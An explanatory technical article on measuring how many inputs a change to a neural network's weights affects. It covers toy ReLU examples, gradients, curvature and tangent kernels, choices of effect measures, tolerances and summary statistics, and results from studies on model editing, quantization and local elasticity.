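# How many inputs a change to a neural network's weights affects

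## What it means for a weight change to affect few inputs or many

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, and computes an output, such as a label or a probability for every possible next word. It does this in stages, combining the input with adjustable numbers called weights. Image classifiers have millions of weights, and large language models have billions. Training is a search for weights that give good outputs.

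Every input passes through the same weights. A language model does not have separate weights for geography and arithmetic, so changing the weights to alter one answer may also alter others. Depending on the change, the number of outputs affected ranges from very few to almost all.

A network's output can be written as f(x, W), where x is the input and W is the list of all its weights. A change to the weights, or perturbation, has a direction v, which sets which weights move and in what proportion, and a size d, which sets how far they move. In a network with two weights, the direction (−1, 0) lowers the first and leaves the second unchanged. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) describe interventions on a network in this form in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. A change is narrow if f(x, W + dv) differs from f(x, W) on few inputs x, and broad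 if it differs on many.

How many inputs a weight change affects matters for several kinds of work. Someone who corrects a fact in a language model wants a narrow change. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) gives the example of the prompt "The president of the United States is", where the completion should change but answers to unrelated prompts should not. *When control meets large language models* (2026) divides inputs into an in-scope region (the edited prompt and prompts close to it in meaning) and an out-of-scope region, where predictions should not change. Language models also recite passages of their training data word for word, which raises copyright and privacy problems. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) edited weights to suppress this recitation and found that the edit also damaged arithmetic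 and the recall of facts. Fine-tuning (further training on a chosen task) can have similar side effects, and Chrisman and colleagues suggest restricting it to selected directions, though they have not tried this. Other researchers want to know what different weights do. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that stores "The sky is blue" along a single direction in its weights. Moving the weights along that direction changes the output on inputs that draw on the fact, and deleting that part of the weights should change nothing on other inputs. If this hypothesis about how networks use their weights holds, a list of the inputs that a direction affects comes close to a description of what the direction is for.

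### Two networks small enough to check by hand

In the one-weight model f(x) = wx, any change to w changes the output for every input except x = 0. For example, when w = 1, the inputs 1 and −1 give the outputs 1 and −1. Lowering w by d changes these outputs to 1 − d and −(1 − d), so both move by d, in opposite directions.

The other model uses rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged and returns zero for everything else, so relu(2) = 2 and relu(−2) = 0. Designers put functions like this between the stages of a network because a stack of purely linear stages is equivalent to one linear stage. Let f(x) = relu(w₁x) + relu(w₂x), with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. At x = 1 the first unit gives 1 and the second gives 0, and at x = −1 these values swap, so the output is 1 in both cases. Suppose we now lower w₁ by d.

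| Amount d | wx at x = 1 | wx at x = −1 | Two-unit model at x = 1 | Two-unit model at x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

Up to d = 1, the change affects the output at x = 1 but not at x = −1, where the first unit stays off and contributes zero. Beyond d = 1, the weight w₁ turns negative and the unit switches on at x = −1. At d = 1.2, the weight is −0.2, the unit contributes relu(0.2) = 0.2, and the output at x = −1 rises from 1 to 1.2. The onset size of the perturbation is the size at which the outputs at other inputs begin to change, here 1.

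The results at 1 and −1 extend to all positive and all negative inputs. As long as d is at most 1, the output falls by dx at a positive x and does not change at a negative x. Whether the change counts as narrow therefore depends on what share of the inputs is positive. It affects half the inputs if half are positive, and one per cent if one in a hundred is positive.

He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, studied the contrast between linear and ReLU networks at a larger scale. They updated the weights on an input x with one step of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which adjusts the weights to reduce the error on one example or a small batch. They then measured how far the prediction moved at a different input x′ and divided that by how far it moved at x. In a linear network, this ratio depends only on the two input vectors and can be large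 even when x′ is far from x. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, they derived the same expression multiplied by the share of the hidden units on at x that are also on at x′. In the two-unit model, that share is zero for x = 1 and x′ = −1, which is why the output at −1 did not change.

He and Su offer their derivation, which assumes randomly drawn weights, as intuition. They also trained networks on two synthetic datasets and measured how the ratio correlated with the distance between inputs. With ReLU units, the correlations were −0.97 and −0.92, meaning that the effect of an update faded steadily with distance. For linear networks of the same sizes, they were −0.48 and −0.14.

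### Loss, gradient and curvature

Running the changed network on every input shows how many inputs the change affects, but only for one direction and one size. To study all directions at once, researchers use calculus, which requires a few standard quantities.

The loss measures how wrong the output is on one input, for instance as half the squared difference between the output and the correct answer. In *Taylor Approximations*, a chapter of lecture notes for a 2021 course, Grosse writes the quantity that training minimises as the average of the losses on the individual examples. The slopes and curvatures of the loss average in the same way, so each can be calculated for a single input or for the whole dataset. Treating every weight as a coordinate and the loss as a height gives a loss landscape, with one landscape for each input and another for the average.

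The gradient lists the slope along each weight: how fast a quantity rises per unit of change in that weight. Slopes of the loss drive training. For the present question the slope of the output matters just as much, and its value along a chosen direction v is the directional derivative. It gives a first-order prediction,

f(x, W + dv) ≈ f(x, W) + d × (slope of the output along v),

with an error that shrinks faster than d as d goes to zero. The guarantee concerns the limit. It gives no bound on the error at any particular size.

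In the two-unit model, suppose w₁ is lowered by d. At the starting weights, the slope of the output with respect to d is −1 at x = 1. It is 0 at x = −1 because, as the course page *Activation Functions and the Vanishing Gradient* explains, a ReLU with negative input has zero gradient. At d = 0.5, the first-order prediction is exact for both inputs. At d = 1.2, it gives −0.2 for x = 1 and 1 for x = −1, while the true outputs are 0 and 1.2. Someone relying only on the gradient at the starting weights would wrongly conclude that no value of d affects the output at x = −1. A slope of zero at the starting weights doesn't indicate how far w₁ can fall before the slope changes.

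Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes. It matters most for the loss of a trained network, because training tends to end near a low point of the average landscape, where the slope is close to zero and the first-order prediction is of little use. Dive into Deep Learning's *Landscapes and Gradient Descent* uses a landscape with height 0.1x₁² + 2x₂², where x₁ and x₂ can stand for two weights. The curvature is 0.2 along the first axis and 4 along the second, so moving one unit from the minimum raises the height by 0.1 in the flat direction and 2 in the steep one.

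With more than one weight, the curvatures form a square table of second derivatives called the Hessian, which has one entry for each pair of weights. The curvature along any direction can be computed from the Hessian by multiplication. In real networks, many directions have a curvature of zero or nearly zero. Grosse attributes this to the network having more weights than it needs, so that moving the weights in some directions does not affect the loss.

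However, a direction can be nearly flat on average even when some inputs depend on it strongly, as the two-unit model shows. Let the correct answer be 1 at both inputs and the loss be half the squared error. Lowering w₁ by d, with d at most 1, produces a loss of d²/2 at x = 1, which is a curvature of 1. At x = −1 the loss and curvature stay at zero, so the average curvature is 0.5. If we add 98 more negative inputs, each with its present output as the correct answer, the average curvature along w₁ drops to 0.01, although it is still 1 at x = 1. This can't happen in the linear model with inputs of 1 and −1, because the curvature along w is 1 at every input and the average stays at 1 however many there are. A low average can therefore mean either that no input depends on the direction or that a few depend on it strongly. Merullo and colleagues made use of this, arguing that each memorised passage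 has its own sharply curved directions, which differ from passage to passage and so look flat once averaged over a dataset.

### Two meanings of "local"

Researchers use the word "local" for two properties that need not occur together. Those who edit language models call a change local if it affects few inputs. *CounterMoral* (2026), on editing moral judgements, calls a change localized if it affects only the targeted facts. For example, an edit that turns "neglecting duties demonstrates irresponsibility" into "neglecting duties demonstrates autonomy" should not bring "autonomy" into the model's judgement of unrelated actions. The score that measures this is usually called locality. In the title of Chrisman and colleagues' paper, "local" instead describes the loss landscape close to the current weights, as opposed to the global landscape far from them.

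The size of a weight change doesn't determine how many inputs it affects. Lowering w₁ by 1 in the two-unit model is a large change, since it sets the weight to zero, but it doesn't change the output on any negative input. Lowering w by only 0.001 in the linear model changes the output on every input except zero. Calling changes "narrow" or "broad" according to how many inputs they affect leaves "local" and "global" free to describe distance from the current weights.

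"Local" has other uses too. In He and Su's "local elasticity", it describes how near one input is to another. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, use "localized perturbations" for changes to only a small part of the network, which is easy to confuse with changes that affect few inputs. Their results show that changing a small part of the network can affect many inputs. They made many copies of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a language model with about seven billion weights, added random noise to each copy, kept the 50 that did best on a small validation set and had those vote on the answers. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 66.6% to 90.8%. Adding noise to a single component of the model's first block, a tiny share of the weights, was enough for at least 85% of that gain, so the vote must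 have changed the original model's answer on at least a fifth of the puzzles.

In practice, researchers connect the two main meanings by using measurements at the current weights to predict how many inputs a change will affect. They compute a slope or a curvature for each input, without changing the weights, and infer which inputs a given direction will disturb. One gradient per input is enough to find the slope along any direction v, because that slope is the dot product of the gradient and v. Researchers can therefore search for directions that affect few inputs instead of testing directions one at a time.

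Experiments are needed to find how far from the current weights such predictions hold. Chrisman and colleagues report that gradient approximations work "reasonably well". They find this somewhat surprising and leave open whether it is true of every mechanism in a network. Dufour and colleagues measured the accuracy of first-order predictions for random directions. They perturbed all the weights of the same seven-billion-weight model, recorded each place where the model's top choice of next token (a word or piece of a word) changed, and checked whether the first-order prediction gave the same change. With noise of standard deviation 0.00025 per weight, it reproduced 97.5% of the changes. This fell to 89.7% at 0.001, the size they used in their other experiments, 47.2% at 0.004 and 25.3% at 0.006.

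So the prediction went from nearly complete to mostly wrong over a 24-fold increase in size, on one model and one task. The measure also covers only actual flips. It does not show how often the first-order prediction was wrong in predicting a flip, and both kinds of error matter for working out which inputs are safe. Results for random directions also do not establish how well the prediction works for directions chosen because they look narrow. In the two-unit model, the gradient was exactly right about x = −1 until the size passed 1, but its value at the start could not distinguish that direction from one that would stay harmless at any size.

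## Deciding what counts as an affected input, and counting

In the two-unit model, each output either changed or stayed exactly the same, but the distinction is rarely so clear in large networks. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent language models the one-letter prompt "x" and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These were enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning on one ordinary conversation, even though the prompt was unrelated to the training text. If any change in an output counts as an effect, a weight update like this one affects "x" and probably most other inputs.

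To count affected inputs, one has to decide how to measure the effect on one input, which inputs to measure, how small an effect to ignore, and how to combine the results. Different choices can lead to counts that differ by a factor of a hundred for the same weight change.

### The effect on one input

The change in loss is the easiest effect to obtain, because training code already computes the loss for each input. It requires a correct answer to compare with, and it can be positive or negative, so increases on some inputs can cancel decreases on others in the average. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reports this cancellation in quantized language models, whose weights are stored with fewer bits. On a standard text dataset, the log-likelihoods of individual tokens looked like the original ones with symmetric noise added, which leaves the average unchanged.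 Taking the absolute change on each input before averaging prevents the cancellation. However, the loss usually depends only on the probability of the correct answer, so it doesn't change when probability moves from one wrong answer to another.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution. If the original network gives answer i the probability pᵢ and the changed network gives it qᵢ, then

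KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The KL divergence between the two networks' output distributions is zero when the distributions match, and it has no upper limit. Its unit is the nat when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Swapping the two networks gives a different value, so a report should state which network supplies p in KL(p‖q).

An alternative is to measure the distance between outputs. For probabilities, a common measure is the total variation distance, ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives the amount of probability that has moved. For networks that output other kinds of numbers, researchers often use the squared difference. Chrisman and colleagues used a normalised squared difference for their toy models and KL for the models that output probabilities. Distances between a classifier's raw scores, before it converts them to probabilities, can mislead because adding the same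 constant to every score changes the scores but leaves every probability the same.

The crudest measure is whether the network's top answer changes. As an example of how the measures give different results, suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C. A is correct, and the original network gives the three answers probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10.

| A, B, C after the change | Change in loss | KL (nats) | Total variation | Top answer flips |
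|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.30 | No |
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | −0.59 | 0.51 | 0.40 | No |
| 0.44, 0.46, 0.10 | +0.13 | 0.008 | 0.06 | Yes |

The flip test detects only the last change, which is by far the smallest in KL and total variation. The first change does not affect the loss.

Counting flips is still appealing because the top answer is often all that a user sees. Dutta and colleagues found that six quantization schemes changed accuracy by at most 2% on seven benchmarks, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. They trace the flips to the margin, the gap in probability between the top two answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, one 4-bit version of Llama2-70b changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. The wrong answers had much narrower margins before quantization. Counting flips therefore picks out inputs with narrow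 margins, whether or not the altered weights have any special connection to them.

KL and total variation also grow at different rates. Doubling a small shift in the outputs doubles the total variation but quadruples the KL. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) compared the averages of both measures with the flip rate, the share of token positions where the top token changed. It used 802 compressed or noise-perturbed copies of 19 open models on five collections of text. The flip rate stayed close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and 95% of the copies between 0.89 and 1.29. KL had no fixed conversion to the flip rate. Among pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%, when models and texts differed, the copy with the lower KL had more flips in 10.8% of pairs, compared with 1.3% for total variation.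 Within one model and one text, the figure for KL was only 0.2%.

That near-equality holds for perturbations that shift the outputs roughly as random noise would. Almeida Felicio did not test fine-tuning in general and warns against assuming that it behaves the same way. A change designed to be narrow could depart from the pattern even further. For any change at any position, however, the same study shows that the top answer can flip only if the total variation there is at least half the margin. In the last row of the table, the margin was 0.10 and the total variation was 0.06, just above the minimum of 0.05.

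How far an output moves is also a poor measure of the damage. Almeida Felicio compared two methods of pruning Gemma-3-4B (setting some of its weights to zero). On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the methods had the same average KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

### The reference set

For a language model, one input is a token position together with all the text before it. The original and changed networks have to be given the same text. If each generates its own continuation, their inputs differ after the first flipped token. The standard solution is teacher forcing, in which both networks predict each next token of a fixed text written by a person or generated by the original network. However, teacher forcing does not show how flips compound when the changed network generates text freely.

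Whether a change counts as affecting few inputs also depends on the choice of text, just as it depended on the share of positive inputs in the two-unit model. Chrisman and colleagues could draw 1,000 inputs for each toy model from a distribution they had defined, but nobody has such a distribution for everything people might ask a large language model. A change that alters only what a model outputs about one small town will look harmless on a thousand random web passages, because probably none of them mentions the town.

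If a change affects a share p of inputs, a random sample of n inputs contains no affected ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this probability is 37%, and it takes about 3,000 inputs to bring it down to 5%. So if a random sample of n inputs contains no affected ones, we can say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 3/n.

Estimating the share of affected inputs takes far more inputs than detecting that it isn't zero. The number of affected inputs in a random sample varies by roughly the square root of its expected value, so estimating a share of 0.1% to within 10% of its value requires about 100 affected inputs, or a sample of 100,000. This assumes the inputs are drawn independently. A thousand token positions from one article aren't independent, because they share a subject and a style, so for rare subjects the number of separate documents is a better guide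 to coverage.

Estimating an average effect takes far fewer examples than finding rare effects, so a stable average can be falsely reassuring. In *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026) trained task vectors with a penalty on the change these vectors cause on other tasks' inputs. Estimating the penalty from 128 to 256 examples of those inputs worked about as well as using 30% of each training set. A few hundred examples can be enough to estimate a typical effect on a task and still include no example of a rare one.

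When the relevant inputs are rare, it makes sense to collect them deliberately and draw a separate random sample of everything else. Pooling the two samples then gives the wrong share of affected inputs. Suppose a change affects all of 500 relevant inputs and 5 of 500 others. The pooled figure is 50.5%, but if relevant inputs make up 0.1% of ordinary text, the change affects only about 1.1% of ordinary text. It is also worth collecting a third group of inputs that resemble the relevant ones without belonging to them. If He and Su's results carry over to larger networks, the change is most likely to spill over to these similar inputs, and a random sample will contain few of them.

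### The tolerance

A network can give different outputs for the same input even when its weights haven't changed. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of addition depends on how the processor divides up the work. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the largest source of variation is batch size, the number of requests the processor handles together.

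In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four language models under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, always choosing the most probable token. In bf16, a 16-bit number format with few significant digits, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on problems from a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 settings. In 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero. In one example, two runs diverged at a single word. The probability of "know" was 49.75% and that of "have" 43.91% in one run, but in the other "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. A flip count would have recorded this input as affected even though the weights had not changed.

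Exact ties make this worse. The bf16 format rounds the raw scores coarsely, and Almeida Felicio found that the top two tokens tied at a median of 1.16% of positions, and at up to 6.21%. A change that truly flips 0.1% of positions could go unnoticed among these ties. Computing the final scores in 32-bit arithmetic is a precaution that takes little compute.

For the noise that remains, one can set the tolerance by running the original network twice on the reference set, with the same differences in hardware and batching as in the real comparison, and recording the effect on every input. All of these effects are noise, so a high percentile of them is a natural tolerance. At the 99th percentile, about 10 of 1,000 inputs will exceed the tolerance by chance, which is too many if the change itself affects only 10. One can choose a stricter percentile, which takes more repeated runs, or subtract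 the expected number of false positives. Blagojevich and Sunderland used subtraction for two decision models, as described in *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a paper on shrinking such models. They reported each effect of quantization as the excess over the flips caused by changing the inference software, restarting it or altering the batch.

Repeated measurement makes smaller effects detectable. Chauvin and colleagues sent their one-letter prompt ten times to each version of a model and averaged the log-probabilities. They assessed the gap between the two averages with a permutation test, which pools the samples, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a gap at least as large. They also compared each original model with itself 1,000 times to learn what gaps noise alone produces. The method was more sensitive than two existing ones to most kinds of change, though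 all three had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small add-on to the weights.

Random guessing is another source of noise. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted the questions that a model got right before further training and wrong after it. Two networks that answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins would show 25% "forgetting" on this measure. For questions with k options, they therefore subtract

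(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after),

which comes to 3% for four options and an accuracy of 70% both times. The correction assumes that guesses before and after are independent. That is plausible in their experiments, where the models sampled their answers at random. It is much less plausible when someone makes a small weight change and always takes the top answer, because the changed network will mostly repeat its old guesses. Subtracting the full amount would then hide real effects. Rerunning the unchanged network with new random seeds measures the sampling noise directly.

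A tolerance set from noise marks the smallest detectable effect, which may be too small to matter. Someone who cares only about large shifts can reasonably set the tolerance higher, as long as they choose it before looking at the results.

### Combining the effects into one figure

Suppose a reference set has 1,000 inputs, and a weight change moves the outputs on 10 of them by 1.0 and on the other 990 by 0.01. The 10 are the relevant inputs, chosen in advance, and the tolerance is 0.1. Four common summaries make this change look very different.

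| Summary | Calculation | Result | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count above tolerance | inputs that move by more than 0.1 | 10 | How many inputs change noticeably? |
| Effective number | (10 + 9.9)² / (10 + 0.099) | 39 | Over how many inputs does the change spread? |
| Off-target share | 9.9 / (10 + 9.9) | 50% | How much of the total change lands on inputs that are not relevant? |
| Ratio of means | 1.0 / 0.01 | 100 | How much more does a relevant input move than another input, on average? |

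All four results are correct. With a tolerance of 0.1, the count excludes an effect of 0.09 and gives effects of 0.11 and 5 equal weight. It suits cases where small shifts are individually harmless, but it depends heavily on the tolerance. Lowering the tolerance to 0.005 raises the count here to 1,000.

The effective number is the square of the summed effects divided by the sum of the squared effects. If k inputs move equally and the rest don't move, it equals k. Multiplying every effect by the same constant doesn't change it. It requires neither a tolerance nor a list of relevant inputs, so it is useful for exploring directions whose purpose is still unknown. In the example it is about 39, which doesn't correspond to any actual group of inputs. It exceeds 10 because the 990 small effects add up to nearly as much as the 10 large ones.

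The off-target share is the fraction of the total change in output that falls on inputs that are not relevant. It includes movements too small to exceed the tolerance, so a weight change can have an off-target count of zero and still have an off-target share of one half. The share is the better measure when small shifts add up, such as over many successive edits to the same network.

The ratio of means measures how selective a change is for an average input, but does not reflect how many other inputs there are. With 990 other inputs, a ratio of 100 corresponds to an off-target share of one half. If the reference set instead had 9,990 other inputs, each moving by 0.01, the count would still be 10 and the ratio still 100, but the off-target share would rise to 91% and the effective number to 1,098. The off-target share and the effective number therefore mean little without knowing what is in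 the reference set.

Choosing the relevant inputs in advance matters for the ratio and the share. If someone applies a random perturbation and then calls the ten inputs it affected most relevant, the ratio will exceed 1 whenever the effects differ at all.

The choice of effect measure also changes the summary numbers. When shifts are small, moving from total variation to KL roughly squares the effects. Squaring the effects in the example turns 0.01 into 0.0001, so the ratio becomes 10,000, the off-target share falls from 50% to 1%, and the effective number drops from 39 to about 10. The same weight change now looks almost perfectly narrow, so it would be a serious mistake to compare a ratio of squared effects from one paper with a ratio of plain distances from another.

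In *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets*, Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) started from He and Su's ratio. It is the inverse of the ratio in the table, so low values mean a narrow change, and 100 would appear as 0.01. For classifiers, they used KL divergence to measure the change at both the trained input and the other one, and averaged the ratio over pairs of images from two classes. They report that this version separates pairs within a class from pairs across classes more sharply. Part of the gain may be arithmetic, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, which turns a ratio of 0.1 into 0.01. Averaging ratios also gives great weight to pairs in which the output for the trained input hardly changed, because that change is the denominator.

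| Study | Effect on one input | What the study reports |
|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | Switch between right and wrong; KL | Share of answers that switch; average KL |
| Almeida Felicio | Any new top token; total variation; KL | Share of positions that flip; averages of the other two |
| Harmon and colleagues | Right to wrong, or wrong to right | Share of questions in each direction, less a chance baseline |
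| Dan and colleagues | Change in prediction, or KL | Other input's effect divided by the trained input's effect |
| Chrisman and colleagues | Change in output | Plots over 1,000 inputs; a relevant-to-irrelevant ratio in words only |
| Porrello and colleagues | Squared change in output, from a first-order prediction | Distributions inside and outside the task; accuracy on target and control tasks |

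Even the two flip rates in the table are defined differently. Dutta and colleagues leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, and including those would raise their MMLU figures by 43%. Chrisman and colleagues call their ratio "very high" without giving a value, so readers can't compare it with other results. They also list the share of inputs on which their decomposition uses each component of a language model, but they compute that share from gradients at the current weights, without changing any weights. Specificity scores for edited facts and the disentanglement error for task vectors are also averages, each over a different set of inputs. Publishing the full distribution of effects, as Porrello and colleagues do for inputs inside and outside a task, shows the spread that a single figure leaves out.

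A reader can sometimes convert one figure into another. To explain why KL behaves differently on different texts, Almeida Felicio divides the average of √KL over token positions by the square root of the average KL. If √KL is taken as the effect, the square of this ratio is the effective number as a share of all positions. The median ratio was 0.38 on the maths problems in GSM8K, where the models were nearly certain of most tokens, and 0.75 on natural text. The change from compressing or perturbing a model was therefore spread over an effective 14% of positions on GSM8K and 56% on natural text.

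## Predicting which inputs will change together

Researchers can use gradients at the current weights to predict which inputs a weight change will affect before they run the changed network. The predictions also help them choose the closely related inputs that a random sample would mostly miss.

### From a gradient step to the tangent kernel

Let δ = dv be the full list of changes to the weights. The first-order prediction for an input x′ then becomes

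f(x′, W + δ) − f(x′, W) ≈ ∇f(x′) · δ,

where ∇f(x′) is the gradient of the output at x′ with respect to the weights, and the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Repeating this for every input in the reference set, and counting the predictions whose size exceeds the tolerance, gives a predicted number of affected inputs.

When the change comes from training, δ itself depends on a gradient. One step of gradient descent on an input x moves the weights by −ηe∇f(x). Here η is the learning rate and e is the slope of the loss with respect to the output at x. For half the squared error, e is simply the output minus the correct answer. Substituting this step for δ gives

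change at x′ ≈ −ηe × K(x′, x), where K(x′, x) = ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x).

K is the tangent kernel, a function that scores pairs of inputs. Neither η nor e depends on x′, so K alone determines how the effect spreads. The output at x′ moves K(x′, x) / K(x, x) times as far as the output at x. If a step uses several inputs at once, their effects add up. Many optimisers, including Adam, rescale the step for each weight, so their steps don't follow the gradient exactly. For these optimisers, the general formula with the actual δ is safer.

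### Why equally similar inputs can respond differently

The kernel is easy to work out for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Let f(x) = relu(w₁·x) + relu(w₂·x) + relu(w₃·x) + relu(w₄·x), where each input and weight vector has two coordinates. The gradient with respect to a unit's weights is x if the unit is on at x, and zero if it is off. A unit therefore adds x·x′ to the kernel if it is on at both x and x′, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the weight vectors are (1, 0), (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3), and we take a gradient step on x = (1, 0), where all four units are on.

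| Input | Dot product with x | Units on at both | K | Movement relative to x | Same network without ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = (1, 0) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A = (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B = (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C = (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 4 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A and B are equally close to x, but the output at A changes four times as much as the output at B because A shares all four active units with x. C is farther from x than B is, yet its output changes three times as much as B's. Without the ReLUs, only the dot product would matter. These figures are exact for small steps, but raising the output at x by more than 1 would switch on a second unit at B.

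The effect also depends on which input we train on. Training on x barely changes the output at B. But K(B, B) is only 1, because a single unit is on at B, so a training step that moves the output at B by 1 moves the output at x by 0.8. To predict an edit's effect on another input, we therefore divide the kernel between the two inputs by the kernel of the trained input with itself.

When the kernel value for two inputs is zero, a small gradient step on either input doesn't change the output for the other, but other weight changes can still affect both outputs. Suppose the gradients at the two inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their dot product is zero, but changing only the first weight moves both outputs by the same amount. The kernel covers only gradient steps, so other perturbations need the general formula.

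### Local elasticity

He and Su used the term "local elasticity" for the way an update's effect gradually fades as inputs become less similar. Besides the ratio of the two output changes, they defined a "kernelized" similarity, which approximates K directly by dividing the fall in the output at x′ by ηe. On one of their synthetic datasets, the ratio averaged 0.44 for a ReLU network and 0.68 for a linear network, so the effect of a typical step spread less to other inputs in the ReLU network.

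For images, similarity in this sense depends little on pixel values. He and Su updated ResNet-152, a trained image classifier, on a photograph of a tabby cat. The predictions for a tiger cat then shifted by a KL divergence of 0.03 and those for a warplane by 0.002, even though the warplane photograph was closer to the tabby in pixel values. They repeated the test with 50 tabby cats, each time measuring 25 images of tiger cats and 25 of warplanes, and the average change was significantly larger for the tiger cats (p = 0.0007). However, the average ratio was higher for warplanes (6.6) than for tiger cats (4.4). They don't explain this, but a few updates that hardly changed the tabby's own prediction could have dominated the averages.

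Their main experiment tested whether the pattern of changes could reveal categories the network had never learned. They gave images from two classes the same label and trained a network to tell them from images of other classes. After each step on an image from the combined group, they recorded how far the prediction moved for every other image in the group, and used these records to sort the images into two clusters. Chance accuracy is 50%. For the handwritten digits 5 and 9, clustering with the ratio was 89.3% accurate, compared with 58.8% for a linear network and 56.3% for clustering on the raw pixels. For 3 and 5, the ratio gave only 50.3%, below the 69.0% from pixels. A convolutional network, a design suited to images, did better with the kernelized similarity, scoring between 64.1% and 97.6% on six pairs of digits.

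The results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, were much weaker. Across six pairs of classes, the best ReLU results ranged from 53.5% to 63.0%, 0.5 to 6.7 points above the best linear results. The digit results support He and Su's view that the clustering confirms local elasticity, but on photographs the changes carried little information about the hidden classes. Training the network beforehand raised the kernelized similarity's score on the digits 5 and 8 from 50.4% with random starting weights to 71.0%, so the useful part of the kernel came from learning and not just from the network's design.

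Su (2021), in *Neurashed*, proposed that inputs change together because they share features. In his simplified model, each input activates a pathway of features, and a training step on that input strengthens every feature on the pathway. A step on a leopard therefore also strengthens much of the pathway for a tiger, but less of the one for a brown bear. Su compared this with VGG-19, a trained image classifier, using 120 photographs per class, and found that a step on one animal had larger effects on similar animals. The model is an analogy, and Su leaves open what its features would correspond to in a real network. He also measured changes in the raw scores, which can shift without changing the probabilities.

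The spread of an update changes as a network trains. Dan and colleagues tracked their KL version of the ratio in ResNet-18 networks trained on three classes at a time, with 20 images per class and five runs. The ratio stayed fairly steady within a class but fell between classes as training went on, so updates became more specific to the class. When they trained a five-layer network to add up the absolute values of 50 numbers, the ratio instead rose quickly while the error was falling fast and then stayed high, so updates late in training spread more widely. A kernel computed at one checkpoint can therefore be misleading about another, and whether the spread grows or shrinks during training depends on the task.

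### Stiffness

The tangent kernel predicts how far an output moves but not whether the move is an improvement. In *Stiffness*, Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019) used gradients of the loss to predict whether it is. If g₁ and g₂ are the loss gradients at two inputs, a small gradient descent step of size ε on the first changes the loss at the second by about −ε g₁·g₂. The step therefore lowers the loss at both inputs when the dot product is positive, but raises it at the second when the dot product is negative. They called this property stiffness and measured it by averaging either the sign of the dot product or the cosine of the angle between the gradients.

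For a network with one output, each loss gradient is e∇f, so the dot product is K multiplied by the two errors. In the example above, x and A have a kernel value of 3.2. If both outputs are too high, correcting x also improves A, but if x is too high and A too low, correcting x makes A worse. The cosine also removes the lengths of the gradients. For x and B its magnitude is 0.4, which doesn't show that training on x moves B by 0.2 while training on B moves x by 0.8.

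Fort and colleagues froze image classifiers at different stages of training and compared gradients between images. They used about 500 images for tasks with ten classes and about 3,000 for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 to about 60% accuracy, stiffness was highest between images of the same class. It was also above average between different classes in the same broader group and, to a lesser degree, among living things and among non-living things. So a change meant for one class is more likely to affect related classes, even though the training labels did not include these broader groups.

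They also estimated how far the effect reaches by plotting stiffness against the distance between images in the same class, fitting a straight line and finding the distance at which it reached zero. This distance, the "dynamical critical length", shrank during training. It was also shorter for networks trained with a higher learning rate, even among networks with the same training loss.

Once the networks began to overfit, average stiffness fell towards zero both within and between classes. This may be compatible with Dan and colleagues' finding that the effect within a class stays steady, because the KL ratio counts any change in the output, whereas stiffness counts a change only to the extent that it consistently helps or harms. An update late in training could still change the outputs for other images of the same class, helping some and hurting others.

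This is the same cancellation that affects average losses, and *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a formula for its amount. If Δℓᵢ is the change in loss on token i, the destructive interference is

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| / Σ |Δℓᵢ|.

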